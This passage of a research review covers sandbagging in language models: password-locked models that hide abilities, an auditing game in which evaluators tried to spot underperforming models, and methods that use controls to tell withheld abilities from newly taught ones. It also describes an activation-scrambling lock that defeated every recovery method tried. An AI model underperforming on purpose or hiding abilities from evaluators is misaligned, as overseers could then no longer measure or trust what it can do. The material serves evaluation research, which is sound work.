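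A model of 1.5 billion parameters can therefore learn to recognise a test and fail it. But the researchers trained it to do that, and none of these experiments shows ordinary preference tuning causing a small model to sandbag. This model's sandbagging would also be easy to detect, since most of the questions have four options and guessing would score about 25%.

### Password-locked models

An evaluator who fails to find a hidden ability can't normally tell whether the search was too weak or there was nothing to find. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained 7B models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For code and mathematics, the weaker model was Pythia-1B. Performance with the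 password showed the true level of the ability, so the researchers could measure how much of it other methods recovered without the password.

Further training on good answers recovered most of the hidden performance with very few examples. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, one example was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, probably because a single letter carries much less information than a whole solution. Training on examples from one branch of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, even when each branch had its own password.

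The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, which made many mistakes, the models did better than Llama 7B but often did far worse than they did with the password, no matter how many examples were used.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training without good examples, by letting the locked model write answers and reinforcing the correct ones. This recovered most of its coding ability. It worked less well for mathematics, where the model was imitating Pythia-1B and its answers were so poor that it rarely produced a correct one to reinforce. GRPO failed for the same reason in Qu's experiments with models that never solved a training problem.

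Le and colleagues repeated the test on eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using science questions with multiple-choice answers. They measured

share recovered = (score after training − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

The table covers the eight models with fewer than ten billion parameters. A value above 100% means the model did better after further training than it had with the password.

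| Model | Score hidden by the lock (points) | Share recovered by further training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80 | 102% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 82 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88 | 101% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 99% |
| Qwen3 4B | 94 | 101% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82 | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90 | 103% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85 | 102% |

The three larger models all recovered 100%, so size had no apparent effect in this range. Adding random noise to the weights, which earlier researchers had proposed for exposing sandbagging, never recovered more than 3%.

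These locks were not very subtle. The lock hid 94 points in Qwen3 4B, so the locked model can't have scored above 6%, which an evaluator would have noticed at once. A model that imitates a weaker one, as in the 2024 study, doesn't have such a conspicuously low score.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect well-disguised sandbagging in models made from a 70B Llama model. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and another team had to identify those models. Using prompts, transcripts and probes, the second team classified one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

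Training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagger's full performance. It sometimes raised normal models' scores too, so a rise after training is weak evidence of sandbagging. Training on other tasks, where the sandbaggers had not underperformed, did not restore the hidden scores, so an evaluator needs at least one good example of the task being tested.

A strong enough password lock can also withstand further training. Le and colleagues trained a model to scramble its internal activations whenever the password was missing. The model scored within four points of its original level with the password, but without it, no method they tried, including further training, recovered more than 19%. An evaluator without the password would have concluded that the ability was gone.

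The measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. On a published model with the same kind of lock, an intervention on the internal activations seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance when Le and colleagues looked only at the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model had to write its answer, much of the text was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35%.

In practice, evaluators have no password to unlock a model's hidden abilities, so they can't measure how much they have missed. As a substitute, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) supplies the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. This needs no training and recovers part of a hidden ability, so it is a sensible first check.

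### Telling a withheld ability from a newly taught one

Further training can teach a model a new ability as well as uncover a hidden one, so an evaluator needs a similar model that never had the ability as a control. The evaluator then compares how much data and how many training steps each model needs to show the ability.

In a hypothetical example, a base model gets 60% on a test in Welsh, and two assistants made from it, A and B, get 10%. A control model of the same size, trained in the same way but without any Welsh text, also gets 10%. The evaluator gives A, B and the control the same training examples and tests them on new questions.

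| Training examples | Assistant A | Assistant B | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 45% | 11% | 10% |
| 100 | 58% | 22% | 14% |
| 250 | 59% | 35% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 52% | 35% |

Both assistants dropped 50 points, so a score of 35% means they have recovered half the loss. Assistant A passes 35% with ten examples, while the control needs a thousand. Ten examples can't teach much Welsh, so tuning must have left most of A's Welsh in place.

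Assistant B needs 250 examples, a quarter as many as the control. It may have kept some Welsh, or it may learn faster for another reason. An experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues is a reason for caution about ratios of this size. They trained networks of 18 million parameters to apply simple functions to short lists of numbers. Some networks learned the task first and the password lock afterwards, while others learned both together from the start. Both groups had the ability, but the second needed two to four times as much data to unlock. A factor of four can therefore come from how training hid an ability, though their experiment had no control that lacked the ability altogether.

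When comparing the models, the evaluator has to count training steps as well as examples. Going over ten examples fifty times takes as many steps as going over five hundred examples once, if the batches are the same size. The evaluator should also choose a suitable learning rate for each model, since a poor one could make the control seem to learn slowly.

The control also shows how much of a gain comes from learning the test's format. If ten examples had raised the control from 10% to 25%, then learning the format could account for 15 of the 35 points A gained. Taylor and colleagues' normal models sometimes improved after one example, so this is a real concern.

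Building such a control is feasible at 100 million parameters but very expensive at 7 billion. Without one, an evaluator can still put an upper limit on how much the model could have learned from the examples. The correct letter in a four-option question carries at most two bits, so the letters of 300 questions carry at most 600 bits, or 75 bytes, far too little to convey the facts behind a broad exam such as MMLU. Greenblatt and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples for multiple-choice questions, so their result is still good evidence that the model already had the knowledge.

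### Whether to test base models as well

If tuning can hide abilities, it seems natural to test the base model too. In an online debate among AI safety researchers, one participant was concerned that Google DeepMind ran its capability tests only on models after RLHF or similar training, which may stop a model from showing an ability without removing it. The participant imagined a chess program whose trainers reward it for putting up a good fight but punish it for winning. Its rating would drop, although it would still contain a great deal of chess knowledge.

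A critic replied that this is mostly false for abilities developers want, such as programming, because tuning rewards them. The critic took the worry more seriously for tasks that models learn to refuse, such as cybercrime or making biological weapons, but expected a little further training to restore performance. The critic also argued that testing base models is a poor safeguard because they do badly at long, open-ended tasks, and proposed instead testing a version that developers have tuned to perform as well as possible, with no safety training. The first participant agreed that such a version could score much higher than the base model but was uneasy about creating it.

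Another participant pointed out that a base model may do best when the task looks like its pretraining text. For chess, that would be the standard notation for recording games rather than a conversation about the next move.

The results for small models support much of the critic's case. DPO raised Olmo 3 7B's MATH score, so testing only its earlier checkpoints would have understated its ability. Kim and Kim's models became much less willing to answer certain questions while their general ability hardly changed, as the critic expected for refusals. Further training also undid ordinary password locks at every size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, though the stronger lock shows that training won't always work.

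The chess example shows a limit of testing base models. To lose narrowly to players of every level, the program has to play well and judge its opponent's strength, so the training could improve its chess while hiding how well it can play. The base model's rating would then also be lower than the trained program's true strength.

Testing the base model is still worthwhile for small models, because developers often publish the base model and it takes little compute to run. If it succeeds at a task the assistant refuses, that is good evidence that the ability existed before tuning. If both fail, the evaluator can give both the same short training and compare how quickly they improve.
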